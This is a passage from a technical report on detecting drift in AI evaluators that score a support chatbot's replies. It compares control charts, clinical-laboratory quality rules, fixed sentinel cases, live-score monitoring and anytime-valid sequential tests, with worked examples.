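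Users of Shewhart charts often add rules about patterns, such as investigating when seven points in a row fall on the same side of the centre. That rule would also have signalled on day 7. But the points for any given seven days will all fall on one side by chance 1.6% of the time, and each extra rule adds more false alarms. Lawson recommends charts with a memory for Phase II because they detect small shifts without these added false alarms.

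### Average run length

The average run length is the mean number of checks before a chart signals. It should be long when nothing has changed and short after a real change. For a Shewhart chart with independent checks, it is 1 divided by the chance of a signal at each check. With limits of three standard errors, that is 1 / 0.0027, or about 370 checks between false alarms. After a lasting shift of one standard error, each check has a 2.3% chance of crossing the limit, so detection takes 44 checks on average.

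Lawson calculated these run lengths for several charts. The points column applies them to the company's live scores.

| Shift in standard errors | Shift in points | Shewhart | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | EWMA, λ = 0.2 | EWMA, λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 370 | 465 | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 155 | 38 | 40 | 58 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 44 | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

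With one check a day, the Shewhart chart would take about six weeks on average to detect a shift of 0.9 points. The CUSUM would take ten days and give fewer false alarms. Narrowing the Shewhart limits to two standard errors would cut its average detection time to about six days, but it would then give a false alarm every 22 days on average.

These detection times are averages, and individual times vary widely. One time in ten, the Shewhart chart would take more than 100 days to detect the 0.9-point shift.

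Lawson notes that people often run the CUSUM together with a Shewhart chart because the CUSUM is slightly slower to detect large shifts. If the company wants only one chart, an exponentially weighted moving average with λ = 0.4 is a reasonable compromise.

After repairing a fault, the company might want a more sensitive chart for a while, in case the repair failed. It can restart both CUSUM totals at 2.5 instead of 0. If the one-standard-error shift remains, this reduces the average time to a signal from 10.4 checks to 6.4. The average time to a false alarm falls only from 465 checks to 430.

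### Charting pass rates

For pass and fail verdicts, the company can use a proportion chart. If p is the usual pass rate and n the number of replies that day, the limits are:

p ± 3 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With a pass rate of 80% and 500 replies, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points, and the limits are 74.6% and 85.4%. A day with 378 passes has a rate of 75.6%, which is within the limits.

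The formula works badly for rare events. Suppose the evaluator flags an average of 0.8 severe failures a day. For rare counts, the standard deviation is about the square root of the average, so the upper limit is 0.8 + 3√0.8, or 3.5. NIST's *What are Control Charts* calculates that such a count exceeds this limit by chance 0.9% of the time, about seven times the rate for a bell curve. The lower limit is negative, so an evaluator that stopped flagging severe failures altogether would never cause a signal. The company could count days without a flag instead. At an average of 0.8 flags a day, eight such days in a row would happen by chance about 0.2% of the time.

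### Changes that leave the average alone

An evaluator can lose much of its ability to tell good replies from bad without changing its average. Suppose it uses only four scores in practice, and its use of them changes like this:

| Score | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10% | 5% |
| 60 | 15% | 10% |
| 80 | 30% | 55% |
| 100 | 45% | 30% |

The average is 82 both times, so none of the charts above would signal, however long the company waited. This is a milder form of what happened to Mistral-Small 3.2 on research proposals.

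The simplest addition is a second chart for the daily standard deviation. *Quality review of typical value ranges in urodynamic measurements* describes this pairing, with one chart used to check that the mean is stable and the other to check the spread. In the example, the standard deviation falls from 19.9 to 15.4. If scores follow a bell curve, the standard error of a standard deviation is about σ / √(2n), or 0.63 points for 500 replies, so the fall is far outside any sensible limit. Real scores don't follow a bell curve, so it is better to set the limits from the daily standard deviations in Phase I.

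Each chart also helps readers interpret signals on the other. If the spread rises by a third, the daily average varies more too, and crosses its three-standard-error limits about 2.4% of the time instead of 0.27%. Without the spread chart, someone could mistake those crossings for a shift in severity.

The company could also run a proportion chart for each score or band of scores. The usual share of 80s is 30%, with limits of 24% and 36%, so a share of 55% would be well outside the limits. These charts show which part of the scale has changed, but each one adds false alarms.

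A single chi-squared test can instead compare the whole distribution with the baseline. For each band, the test squares the difference between the observed and expected counts and divides by the expected count, then adds up the results. With 500 replies, the expected counts are 50, 75, 150 and 225, and the observed counts are 25, 50, 275 and 150. The total is 12.5 + 8.3 + 104.2 + 25 = 150. If the distribution had not changed, the total would exceed 14.2 only 0.27% of the time.

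For scores that take many values, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test doesn't require choosing bands. It compares the share of replies at or below each possible score before and after, and takes the largest gap. Here the largest gap is at a score of 80, where the share rises from 55% to 70%. With 500 replies and a well-measured baseline, a gap of more than about 8 percentage points would rarely occur by chance.

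The Wasserstein distance measures how much the scores have moved, which neither result shows. It is the average number of points by which scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the example it is 6 points, even though the average score hasn't changed.

Tests of the whole distribution can miss a small but serious change at one end. If the share of very low scores rose from 1% to 3%, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap would be about 2 percentage points, below the 8 needed for a signal. A proportion chart for those scores would have an upper limit of 2.3% and would signal on most days. It is probably best to use separate charts for the average, the spread and the proportion of whichever scores matter most, and to test the whole distribution less often.

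### Assumptions that live scores break

The run lengths above assume that scores are independent, traffic is stable, and the company knows the scores' normal average and spread. All three assumptions usually fail for live scores. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) argues that a deployed model's output is better treated as a dependent process than as isolated answers, because users adapt to earlier replies and the information the model looks up changes.

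The formula assumes that scores within a day are independent. Suppose instead that the 500 replies come in groups of ten about the same problem, and scores within a group have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the daily average is then 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large as the formula assumes, so the correct limits are ±4.5 points instead of ±2.7. The company doesn't need to estimate this correlation if it calculates the limits from the variation in the daily averages, which already includes the correlation's effect.

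**Independence between days.** For a chart with one value per day, Lawson recommends estimating the standard deviation as the average absolute difference between consecutive days divided by 1.128. This keeps an undetected shift during Phase I from inflating the limits. But the estimate is too low when consecutive days' averages are positively correlated, for instance because an outage produces complaints all week. With a correlation of 0.5, it is about 30% too low, and false alarms rise from 0.27% of days to 3.4%.

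One repair is to predict each day's average from the day before and chart the prediction errors. If yesterday's average was 2 points below the centre and the correlation between consecutive days is 0.5, the prediction for today is 1 point below. This makes the chart less sensitive to lasting shifts. A 2-point drop appears in full on the first day, but only 1 point of it shows on later days because the prediction already includes the other half. Xie similarly defines the change to detect as a change in how scores behave given what came before.

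**Weekly cycles.** Suppose scores average 81 on weekdays and 84.5 at weekends, when customers ask easier questions. With limits of 79.3 and 84.7, more than 40% of weekend days would cause a false alarm. If the company instead estimated one standard deviation from all its daily averages, the cycle would widen the limits to about ±5.4 points and hide real shifts. The company should give each day of the week its own centre line, or at least use separate lines for weekdays and weekends. Eight weeks of data would be enough to estimate the Monday average with a standard error of about a third of a point.

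**Stable traffic.** In the earlier example, a rise in billing disputes alone lowered the average from 82 to 76. The company can remove this effect by giving each topic a fixed weight. If password replies still average 90 and disputes 70, weights of 60% and 40% give 82 whatever the day's mix. When a topic has only a few replies that day, the weighted average is noisier, so the control limits must be wider.

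When many features of a reply affect its score, the company can fit a model on the Phase I data that predicts each score from the topic, language, length of the email and so on, then chart the difference between actual and predicted scores. This corrects only for features in the model, and the model can't predict scores for replies about a product that no customer mentioned in Phase I. Adjusting for anything the evaluator produces, such as the length of its justification, is also a mistake, since that could remove the change the company is looking for.

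Any baseline is an estimate. In Lawson's simulation of the usual Phase I study, the estimated standard deviation was too low half the time and more than 10% too low in a tenth of cases. A 10% underestimate narrows limits of three standard errors to 2.7 and increases false alarms from one every 370 checks to one every 144. Gandy and Kvaløy's method repeatedly resamples the Phase I data to find limits wide enough to give the intended run length 90% of the time. In Lawson's example with 100 baseline observations, it raised the multiplier L from 2.938 to 3.384.

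Many dashboards compare today's average score with that of the past week, so their limits move with the scores and can miss slow drift. Suppose the evaluator becomes harsher by 0.05 points a day. After 90 days the average has fallen by 4.5 points, but on a typical day it is only 0.2 points below the average of the previous seven days. With fixed limits, the average would reach the lower limit in about eight weeks, and a CUSUM would signal sooner.

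The company should therefore freeze its limits after Phase I and reset them only when it has investigated a change and decided to accept it. Fixed limits eventually become outdated. Xie cites work on groups of AI agents, for which a fixed baseline may be inadequate because the agents learn and their inputs adapt to them. A company whose product changes every month has a similar problem, and could compare new scores with both the frozen baseline and recent scores.

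### FAMOS: charts for AI that reads X-rays

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) shows how to adjust a CUSUM for a changing mix of cases. The study monitored two commercial applications that look for abnormalities in chest X-rays, using old X-rays to simulate deployment at two British hospital trusts, with 898 images at one and 564 at the other. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, the company whose platform they tested.

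For each abnormality, the researchers used baseline cases to fit a model that predicts the chance of a positive result from the patient's age and sex. Two CUSUM charts then compared each result with its prediction, one to detect a doubling of the odds of a positive result and the other to detect a halving.

The support company could apply the same calculation to its pass and fail verdicts. Let p be the predicted chance that a reply fails. To look for a doubling of the odds of failure, the company would add ln(2 / (1 + p)) to the total for each failure and subtract ln(1 + p) for each pass. The total can't go below zero.

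| Reply | Predicted chance of failure | If it fails | If it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | 10% | +0.60 | −0.10 |
| Billing dispute | 40% | +0.36 | −0.34 |

A failed password reply is more surprising than a failed dispute, so it counts for more. If the company suddenly receives many more disputes and the usual 40% of them fail, the total tends to decrease, and the change in mix doesn't cause an alarm.

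No formula gives the right limit when the predicted chance differs from case to case. For each abnormality, Luis and colleagues simulated 5,000 sequences of results from an unchanged application and chose limits that about 5% of the sequences crossed.

Most charts stayed within their limits. One application's charts signalled for three abnormalities. It reported one kind of lung opacity more often than expected and two abnormalities of the aorta less often. The other application's charts signalled once, because it reported a mass in the middle of the chest too often.

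These signals are weak evidence that the charts detected anything. Neither vendor updated its application during the study, so there was no known change to detect. The researchers also didn't correct for the number of charts, and at a 5% false-alarm rate, 80 charts would produce about four signals by chance. The predictions used only age and sex, so a change in how ill the patients were could also have caused a signal. Luis and colleagues present the study as a test of feasibility, and it showed that the system could process an image and update the dashboard in about 20 seconds.

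The chart results come from only one of the two trusts because the platform deleted its raw monitoring data after 30 days and the researchers extracted the other trust's data too late. A company that charts live scores should keep them much longer than it expects an investigation to take.

FAMOS also monitored the images themselves, which is a way to check whether traffic is stable. It converted each image into a list of numbers describing its features and flagged 78 of the 898 images as unusual. That count means little because the researchers chose a threshold that would flag nearly a tenth of any set. They traced 90% of the flagged images to real problems such as poor positioning, which is a more useful result.

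The study also tracked how often people agreed with the AI. At each trust, four readers each reviewed 180 X-rays over ten sessions and accepted or rejected the AI's findings. Agreement didn't rise at one trust, but at the other, a model that pooled the readers estimated that it rose from about 70% to 83%. No single reader's CUSUM crossed its limits there. The pooled analysis had more data, so it could detect a trend that was too small for the individual charts. There were no correct answers to compare with, so the rise could mean that readers learned when to trust the AI or that they stopped checking it. People who label replies after seeing the evaluator's score could drift towards it in the same way.

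### Levey-Jennings charts and the Westgard rules

Control charts also work for fixed cases, and clinical laboratories have used them this way since the early 1950s. A Levey-Jennings chart plots repeated measurements of control material, with lines at one, two and three standard deviations from the mean. Ialongo (2025) explains in *Use of Hoteling's T2 multivariate control chart for effective monitoring* that laboratories don't just chart patients' results because these vary between people and within the same person, which hides changes in the analyser.

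Early charts used limits of two standard deviations. *Internal quality control*, a history of the subject, says these limits caused many false rejections, so Westgard proposed a combination of rules in the 1980s. In a rule's name, the first number is usually how many results must exceed the limit, and the second is the limit in standard deviations. The definitions below come from *COVID-19 mitigates the response to TKIs in patients with CML*, a leukaemia study that used the rules to check a genetic test.

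| Rule | Condition | Usual meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1-2s | One result beyond 2 SD | Warning only |
| 1-3s | One result beyond 3 SD | A shift or more scatter |
| 2-2s | Two results beyond 2 SD, in one run or in a row | A shift |
| R-4s | Two control results more than 4 SD apart | More scatter |
| 4-1s | Four results in a row beyond 1 SD on the same side | A small, lasting shift |

Giannoli and colleagues say such rules should have a more than 90% chance of detecting an error and a false-rejection rate below 5%. Gruber, Hausch and Mueller (2024), in *Internal Quality Controls in the Medical Laboratory*, add that a laboratory needs a second set of limits based on how much error could affect a medical decision. These limits are equivalent to the company's tolerance.

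The support company can apply the same rules to its sentinel results. With 50 cases, the average deviation from baseline has a standard error of 1.13 points. Suppose four daily runs give deviations of −1.4, −1.9, −1.3 and −1.6. None reaches the warning level of 2.3 points, but all four are more than one standard error below zero, so the 4-1s rule signals. If nothing had changed, four given runs would trigger the rule about 0.13% of the time. *Improving quality control for in‐clinic hematology analyzers* gives a similar example with simulated data, where the 4-1s rule signals before the 1-3s rule.

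A violation of the R-4s rule can mean something different for an AI evaluator. Laboratories treat results on opposite sides of the mean as a sign of random error. If the company charts its good and bad sentinel replies separately, the same pattern could mean that the evaluator has become more lenient on one group and harsher on the other, as Gemma 4 did with research proposals. A second run can help distinguish such a shift from random error, which is unlikely to repeat the pattern.

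Separate charts also don't account for the tendency of control results to move together. Ialongo charted three concentrations of an epilepsy drug over 84 runs and found correlations above 0.6 between them. A single chart can account for this with Hotelling's T², which measures how unusual a combination of results is given how they normally vary together. Suppose two groups of sentinel cases have a correlation of 0.7. By chance, T² would exceed 11.8 only 0.27% of the time. If both groups are two standard errors above baseline, T² is 4.7, which is unremarkable. If one is two standard errors above and the other two below, T² is 26.7, far beyond that threshold.

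Ialongo reports that the three separate charts, with limits of two standard deviations, signalled in 12 runs and the combined chart in none. Three independent charts with those limits would signal in about 11 of 84 runs by chance, so many of the 12 could be false alarms. But the article lists a likely cause for each, and in two of the 12 runs T² was 11.6 and 15.8, above the article's limit of 11.3. The higher value came from a run with a blocked needle, a fault a laboratory would want to detect. The comparison supports using a combined chart to reduce false alarms, but it doesn't show that the chart was right to give no signal in every run.

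The company could also put its sentinel results on a CUSUM, which would detect a lasting shift of 1.13 points in about ten runs on average. An accurate baseline matters more with a CUSUM, because the chart adds up the baseline's error along with any real change. If the baseline were too high by half a standard error, the chart would signal after about 38 runs even though the evaluator hadn't changed. Averaging 20 baseline runs reduces the typical error to about a fifth of a standard error, if the runs' errors are independent.

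## Fixed cases and live score charts compared

Sentinel cases are a source of data, while a control chart is a rule for deciding from a series of numbers whether to investigate or carry on. People often treat them as rival methods, but the company can apply any decision rule to either sentinel cases or live scores. For example, a laboratory's Levey-Jennings chart tracks fixed material, and Target applies simple thresholds to live scores. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), a study of how to calibrate AI evaluators, suggests running a CUSUM or a moving average chart on the results from a fixed set of prompts and answers.

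The choice of alert rule can greatly affect how often false alarms occur, even on the same data. *Who Drifted* compares three rules on the same streams of fixed cases from one of its two datasets. A simple test of recent scores, repeated after every new score, gave a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing changed. A carefully tuned classical change detector did so in 8%, and the study's own method in 3%. A company that tried only the simple test might wrongly blame the fixed cases for the false alarms.

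The real choice is therefore between fixed cases and live scores as the thing to monitor.

### One fall, three causes

The support company's evaluator scores 500 live replies a day, with a usual average of 82 and a lower control limit of 79.3. The average now falls to 79. Any of the three causes described earlier could be responsible:

- The evaluator has become 3 points harsher on everything.
- The chatbot's replies have got worse and deserve 3 points less on average.
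- Customers are asking about different things. If 10% of traffic moves from a topic where replies average 80 to one where they average 50, the overall average falls by 0.10 × (80 − 50) = 3 points.

| Cause | Live average | Live average with fixed topic weights | Sentinel mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsher evaluator | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Worse chatbot | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Different questions | −3 | 0 | 0 |

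The live chart behaves the same way in all three cases, with about a 64% chance of a signal on the first day. A more sensitive chart of the same average would signal sooner, but it still couldn't distinguish between the causes.

The sentinel mean falls only when the evaluator becomes harsher. After a 3-point shift, a single run of 50 cases has only a 36% chance of crossing its 3.4-point limit. Averaging five daily runs reduces the standard error from 1.13 to about 0.5 points (1.13 / √5). A 3-point fall is then easy to detect if the baseline is accurate and the noise is independent between runs.

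### Why fixed cases isolate the evaluator

*Who Drifted* sets out the argument formally. The result on a fixed case depends on the stored case, its human label and the current evaluator. A worse chatbot or a new mix of customers changes neither the case nor the label. If the results change by more than chance can explain, the evaluator must have changed.

For the support company, the argument needs these premises:

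1. The software that prepares the evaluator's input and extracts its score has not changed.
2. Nobody has changed the reference outputs.
3. The evaluator treats sentinel cases as it treats live replies.

The company can conclude that the evaluator has changed only if the pipeline and references have stayed the same. Concluding that live scores have shifted in a similar way also depends on the evaluator treating reference cases and live cases alike.

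Comparing an evaluator's scores over time assumes that the pipeline around it stays the same, and that assumption can fail without anyone noticing. Xia and colleagues restored tool calls that their software had been leaving out, while keeping each evaluator's configuration the same. Claude Opus 5 went from flagging 2 of 30 wrong steps as errors to flagging 20, and GPT-5.6 Luna went from flagging 23 of 30 correct steps to flagging 7. Anyone who saw only the scores would probably have concluded that the models had changed.

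A shift in sentinel scores can therefore come from any part of the measuring process, including the model. If the software is at fault, the alarm is still valid, because live replies go through the same software and get distorted scores too. Switching to another model wouldn't fix that, so the company should check the saved input text first.

An expert label doesn't affect the measured drift as long as the label stays the same. In the earlier example, where the evaluator's score for a reply rose from 66 to 71, the gap between the evaluator's score and the experts' score grows by 5 points, whatever score the experts gave. But if someone "corrects" the label from 60 to 65 between the two checks, the gap is 6 points both times and the drift goes undetected.

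*Who Drifted* recommends periodically relabelling the cases against the current standard so that the labels don't go out of date. Relabelling also means setting a new baseline.

Laboratories have long worried about whether analysers react to control materials as they do to patients' blood, a property called commutability. The reactions may differ because manufacturers add stabilisers to control materials and adjust their concentrations. *Internal quality control* describes how some organisations instead froze human samples at −80 °C without processing them further. That solved the problem, but preparing enough material for daily use is difficult and storing it is expensive. The support company can copy real emails for almost nothing, although its evaluator might still identify them as tests.

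Even if the evaluator treats every case alike, a shift may differ in size between the fixed cases and live traffic. The Gemma upgrade looked larger on Zhang and Yang's fixed cases than on their ordinary pool, while the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 looked smaller. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the 48 fixed proposals and 0.73 stricter on 220 others. With an acceptance mark of 6, the verdict changed on 12.5% of the fixed proposals and 33% of the others.

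### Drift on one topic

Five of the company's 50 sentinel cases concern refunds. If the evaluator starts scoring refund cases 15 points lower and its other scores stay the same, the sentinel mean falls by 5 × 15 / 50 = 1.5 points. That is less than half the 3.4-point limit, so a single run would raise an alert only about 5% of the time.

The effect on refund replies is large. If their live scores initially average 82 with a standard deviation of 15, the share scoring below the pass mark of 70 rises from 21% to 58%.

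A separate limit for refunds would catch the change. With five cases, the standard error is 8 / √5, or 3.6 points, so the limit is 10.7 and a run would exceed it 88% of the time. If the company sets limits for ten topics and keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 0.27%, each limit widens to 13 points. The chance of catching the change then falls to 71%, still far better than 5%.

A CUSUM on the overall sentinel mean would also detect the fall, but more slowly. A fall of 1.5 points is 1.3 standard errors, which would take about seven runs on average to detect. The signal wouldn't show which topic was responsible.

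Li pools all the fixed cases in *Who Drifted*, reasoning that a changed evaluator probably affects every topic. Splitting the cases by topic reduces statistical power, but the assumption is doubtful. In Zhang and Yang's study, the Qwen upgrade that raised scores on research proposals produced no detectable shift on 48 code reviews. Proposals and code differ more than refund and password emails do, so this result doesn't show how common topic-limited drift is in customer support. Still, relying on a pooled mean alone seems risky.

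Live scores have the same weakness. *Who Drifted* simulates a product that gets worse on one topic and one scoring criterion. A monitor that pooled the topics never detected a mild decline, even when a strong evaluator scored 30% of the items, while one that tracked each topic separately detected it on the same budget. The company should split its results by topic whether it uses fixed cases or live scores.

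### Material outside the fixed set

A sentinel set frozen in March contains no questions about a product launched in June. It also contains only replies the chatbot wrote in March. If the company switches the chatbot to a new model, live replies may change in style and quality while the stored ones stay the same.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested how evaluators perform when newer models write the answers being judged. They trained three models to pick the correct answer from a pair, using three training methods and answers written by older, weaker models. On olympiad-style mathematics problems, every combination of model and method did worse when newer, stronger models had written the answers. All the evaluators also did worse on questions that were not in their training data.

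A fixed set of the older answers would not have revealed any of this. The evidence applies most directly to small evaluators trained for one task. A large general model working from a prompt may handle new material better.

Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, provide closer evidence from online shopping. They used German and English customer conversations that people had scored from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. They had an evaluator score 500 conversation turns and abruptly changed the mix of human scores after turn 214. In one type of stream, GPT-5.4 nano with a tuned rubric was off by a median of 0.37 points over the 51 turns before the change and 0.66 over the 51 turns after it.

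Neither the model nor the prompt changed between those two stretches, so scores on a sentinel set would have stayed flat. Kleinkop and colleagues call this loss of agreement "judge drift", although the evaluator stays the same. One likely explanation is that the rubric had been tuned to fit the earlier material, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

Even an ordinary length limit could cause a problem that fixed cases miss. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) describes an evaluator for simulated customer-service conversations. If a transcript exceeds 12,000 characters, the software removes the middle before the evaluator reads it. If a company with this limit had only short sentinel conversations while its live ones were getting longer, the evaluator would judge more and more live conversations with parts missing, but the sentinel scores wouldn't change.

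### When flat scores are misleading

Fixed cases can reveal when a harsher evaluator and a better chatbot cancel out in the live average. If the evaluator scores 3 points lower and the chatbot's improvement adds 3 points, the live average stays at 82 but the mean score on the fixed cases falls by 3, which suggests that the chatbot has improved.

Live scores can also stay flat after a deployed product has changed. In *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) found that this happened when the changes left the scored outputs much the same.

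Neither fixed cases nor live score charts reliably reveal that an evaluator has been wrong from the start. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, two independent calls to the evaluator gave different verdicts on only about 2% of conversations, yet the main finding is that the evaluator tends to pass conversations that should fail. The researchers counted split verdicts as passes, which adds slightly to this bias.

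Likewise, a repeatable evaluator with a strong position bias, such as Qwen 3 8B in the tests by Norman and colleagues, could keep both the live chart and the sentinel results steady for months. Human labels on the sentinel cases can reveal such errors, but only for the kinds of material in the set. Norman and colleagues also found that Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 evaluators on one benchmark and twentieth on another, so an evaluator's good agreement with people in one area is weak evidence that it will agree with them in another.

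### Cost, speed and coverage

Clinical laboratories have decades of experience with both sources. *Clustering of patient-derived laboratory data* explains that laboratories test control materials only periodically because the materials are expensive. *Moving average procedures as an additional tool for real-time analytical quality control* points out that if an analyser goes wrong between two control runs, the laboratory may send out incorrect results before the second.

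One alternative is to monitor the average of patients' results, which *A Two-Tier Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control Program* traces to Hoffmann and Waid in 1965. According to *Impact of combining data from multiple instruments on performance*, this method can detect errors sooner, costs less and avoids unrepresentative control material, but needs more complex statistics and software.

It also needs fairly uniform patients. *Internal quality control* says the method suits substances that the body keeps within a narrow range, such as calcium, and measurements from stable patient populations. The two-tier programme handles a mixed population by grouping patients by department, much as the support company might chart each topic separately.

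*Clustering of patient-derived laboratory data* adds that fixed controls can miss errors that build up slowly. This is partly due to the decision rule, since a CUSUM chart of the same control results would catch slow drift sooner.

A sentinel run costs the support company little, so the time between runs matters more than the price. A faulty evaluator could score 3,500 live replies between weekly runs, but only 500 between daily runs.

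Each fixed case also provides more information about the evaluator than a live reply does. The case-by-case differences have a standard deviation of 8, compared with 20 for live scores. Even if the product and its customers stayed the same, the company would need 50 × (20 / 8)², or about 310, live replies to measure a shift as precisely as it can with 50 fixed cases.

The table adds another source, a fresh sample of live replies that people score, such as the one Netflix collects each week.

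| | Fixed cases | Live scores | Fresh human-labelled sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cost | Small, for repeated calls | Almost none if the evaluator already scores the replies | High, for people's time |
| Speed | At the next run | As replies arrive | After people have scored the sample |
| Labels needed | None to detect a change, some to judge whether it is an improvement | None | One or more for every reply |
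| Coverage | Only the kinds of material in the set | All the traffic that the evaluator scores | Current traffic, but few rare cases |
| What can move the result | The evaluator or its pipeline | The evaluator, the product or the mix of questions | The evaluator, the material or the human standard |
| Important blind spot | New topics and new kinds of reply | Changes that cancel out | Small losses of accuracy |

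### Separate tests for changed data and lost accuracy

A change in live traffic doesn't always make an evaluator less accurate. If the company receives more password questions and the evaluator judges replies to them as accurately as it judges the rest, its overall accuracy stays the same. An evaluator can also lose accuracy while the emails look the same, for instance because a new refund policy has changed which replies are correct.

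Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue for testing these possibilities separately. They cite a review that found plans for monitoring after deployment in only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. Many existing checks, they say, are manual and sporadic. They propose two kinds of statistical test:

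- A data test starts from the hypothesis that the data have the same distribution now as before deployment. To test for a change in the inputs alone, a hospital needs no correct answers.
- A performance test starts from the hypothesis that performance has fallen by no more than a tolerated amount, τ. If M₀ is the performance before deployment and M₁ the performance now, the hypothesis is M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ. Measuring M₁ requires correct answers for recent cases.

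The support company could apply the data test to the topics and lengths of its emails, and the performance test to the evaluator's agreement with people. A single chart of live scores would not replace either test, because it does not show what customers asked or what score each reply deserved.

Dolin and colleagues also warn that an average can hide losses in one group. Suppose the evaluator used to agree with people on 90% of both password replies and billing disputes, but now agrees on 98% of password replies and 78% of billing disputes. If 60% of traffic concerns passwords and the rest concerns billing, overall agreement is still 0.6 × 98 + 0.4 × 78 = 90%. Dolin and colleagues therefore propose also testing whether correct and incorrect predictions have moved between groups, even when the total is the same.

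The paper by Dolin and colleagues covers only models that predict things such as diagnoses, and it explicitly excludes language models. They would look for a change in the data first and test performance only if they found one. This order reduces the number of labels needed if the hospital's model stays fixed. But a provider can change the model behind a rented evaluator while the emails stay the same. The data test would then find nothing, so nobody would run the performance test. The company therefore needs the sentinel check as well, and should check accuracy if either one raises an alert.

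The company needs fresh human labels to check whether the evaluator is right about current replies. It needs them when it launches a product, changes the chatbot's model or adopts a new policy, and when the data test finds unfamiliar emails. A smaller routine sample is also worthwhile in quiet periods, because an evaluator can be consistently wrong. The company should choose the replies at random within each topic, since picking only low-scoring ones would miss bad replies that the evaluator had passed.

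Kleinkop and colleagues tested a monitor that used such labels to retune the evaluator's rubric whenever the average error over the last 20 human-scored turns reached 0.4 points. The median error over the whole stream was 0.47, compared with 0.53 when retuning followed a fixed schedule. With a window of 50 turns and a threshold of 0.6, the median error was 0.56, slightly worse than with the fixed schedule. The experiment supplied a human score for every turn immediately, which few companies could afford.

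Even a well-chosen sample needs to be large. Suppose true agreement with people has fallen from 90% to 84%. Showing that it has fallen at all, with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, takes about 385 labelled replies from each period. Showing that it has fallen by more than a 3-point tolerance takes about 1,540. With 100 from each period, the standard error of the difference is 4.7 points, so the company could reliably detect only a much larger loss.

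## Telling a changed evaluator from a changed product

The support company can chart its live scores and re-score its sentinel cases, but it still needs a rule for interpreting an alarm from either. *Who Drifted* proposes one. Li ran two monitors side by side, one on live scores and one on fixed cases with human labels, and combined their alarms into a verdict: "none" if nothing seems to have changed, "system" if the product has changed, and "judge" if the evaluator has.

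Both monitors check for an alarm after every new score, which can mean hundreds of checks a week, and ordinary statistical tests aren't designed for such repeated checking.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

Running a test with a 5% false-alarm rate more than once raises the overall chance of a false alarm above 5%. In 1974 the statistician Klim McPherson explained to doctors how this happens when researchers repeatedly test the accumulating results of a clinical trial. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) recounts that ten tests raise the chance of a false positive from 5% to nearly 20%. Keeping it at 5% requires a stricter threshold of 1.07% for each test. That correction works for a trial with a planned number of tests, but a company monitoring an evaluator keeps testing indefinitely.

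Running more tests raises the chance of a false positive. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated a survey experiment in which nothing had any effect, and ran a test at the 5% significance level after every ten respondents, from 100 to 2,500. About 35% of the simulations gave a false positive at some point. If the 241 tests had been independent, nearly all the simulations would have, but each test reused all the earlier answers, so neighbouring tests gave similar results.

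A rolling test drops old scores as new ones arrive, so it has more chances to give a false alarm. Li used one at the 5% level to compare recent sentinel results with the baseline after every re-score. This simple test gave a false alarm in 75% of unchanged streams, and in 67% on a second dataset.

### A bet against "nothing has changed"

*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes tests that stay valid however often someone checks the results. In such a test, a hypothetical gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against the claim that nothing has changed, at odds that are fair if the claim is true. If it is true, no betting strategy makes money on average, so a large gain is evidence against the claim.

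Li turns each re-scored sentinel case into such a bet. With all scores converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the rescaled gap is:

g = (evaluator's score − human label + 1) / 2

The value of g is 0.5 when the evaluator agrees with the human label and higher when the evaluator scores above it. The baseline q is the average of g over the whole sentinel set at the start. If the support company's evaluator initially scored 6 points above the experts on average, q is (0.06 + 1) / 2 = 0.53.

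Each re-score multiplies the gambler's wealth by one of these factors:

- betting that the evaluator has become harsher: 1 + λ × (q − g)
- betting that it has become more lenient: 1 + λ × (g − q)

(The paper's prose swaps the names of the two directions, but its formulas work as shown here.) The stake λ must be set before the new score arrives and be small enough that the factor can't be negative. In this example, the largest allowed stakes are 1 / (1 − 0.53), about 2.1, for a harsher evaluator and 1 / 0.53, about 1.9, for a more lenient one.

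The table follows three re-scores with a stake of 1.5. Both wealths start at 1.

| Case | Human label | New score | g | "Harsher" factor | "Harsher" wealth | "More lenient" wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 60 | 50 | 0.45 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Password | 85 | 83 | 0.49 | 1.06 | 1.19 | 0.83 |
| Billing | 30 | 40 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 1.15 | 0.85 |

For the refund case, the gap is −0.10, so g is 0.90 / 2 = 0.45 and the factor is 1 + 1.5 × (0.53 − 0.45) = 1.12. The password score is 2 points below its label, but the evaluator used to score 6 points above the labels on average, so this is also weak evidence that it has become harsher. The billing score is further above its label than usual, so the "harsher" bet loses a little. At this pace, the wealth would reach 100 after about 98 re-scores.

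In the experiments, Li sets the stake to the average of the past deviations from q divided by the average of their squares, up to the allowed maximum. The stake therefore grows when the deviations keep falling on the same side of q.

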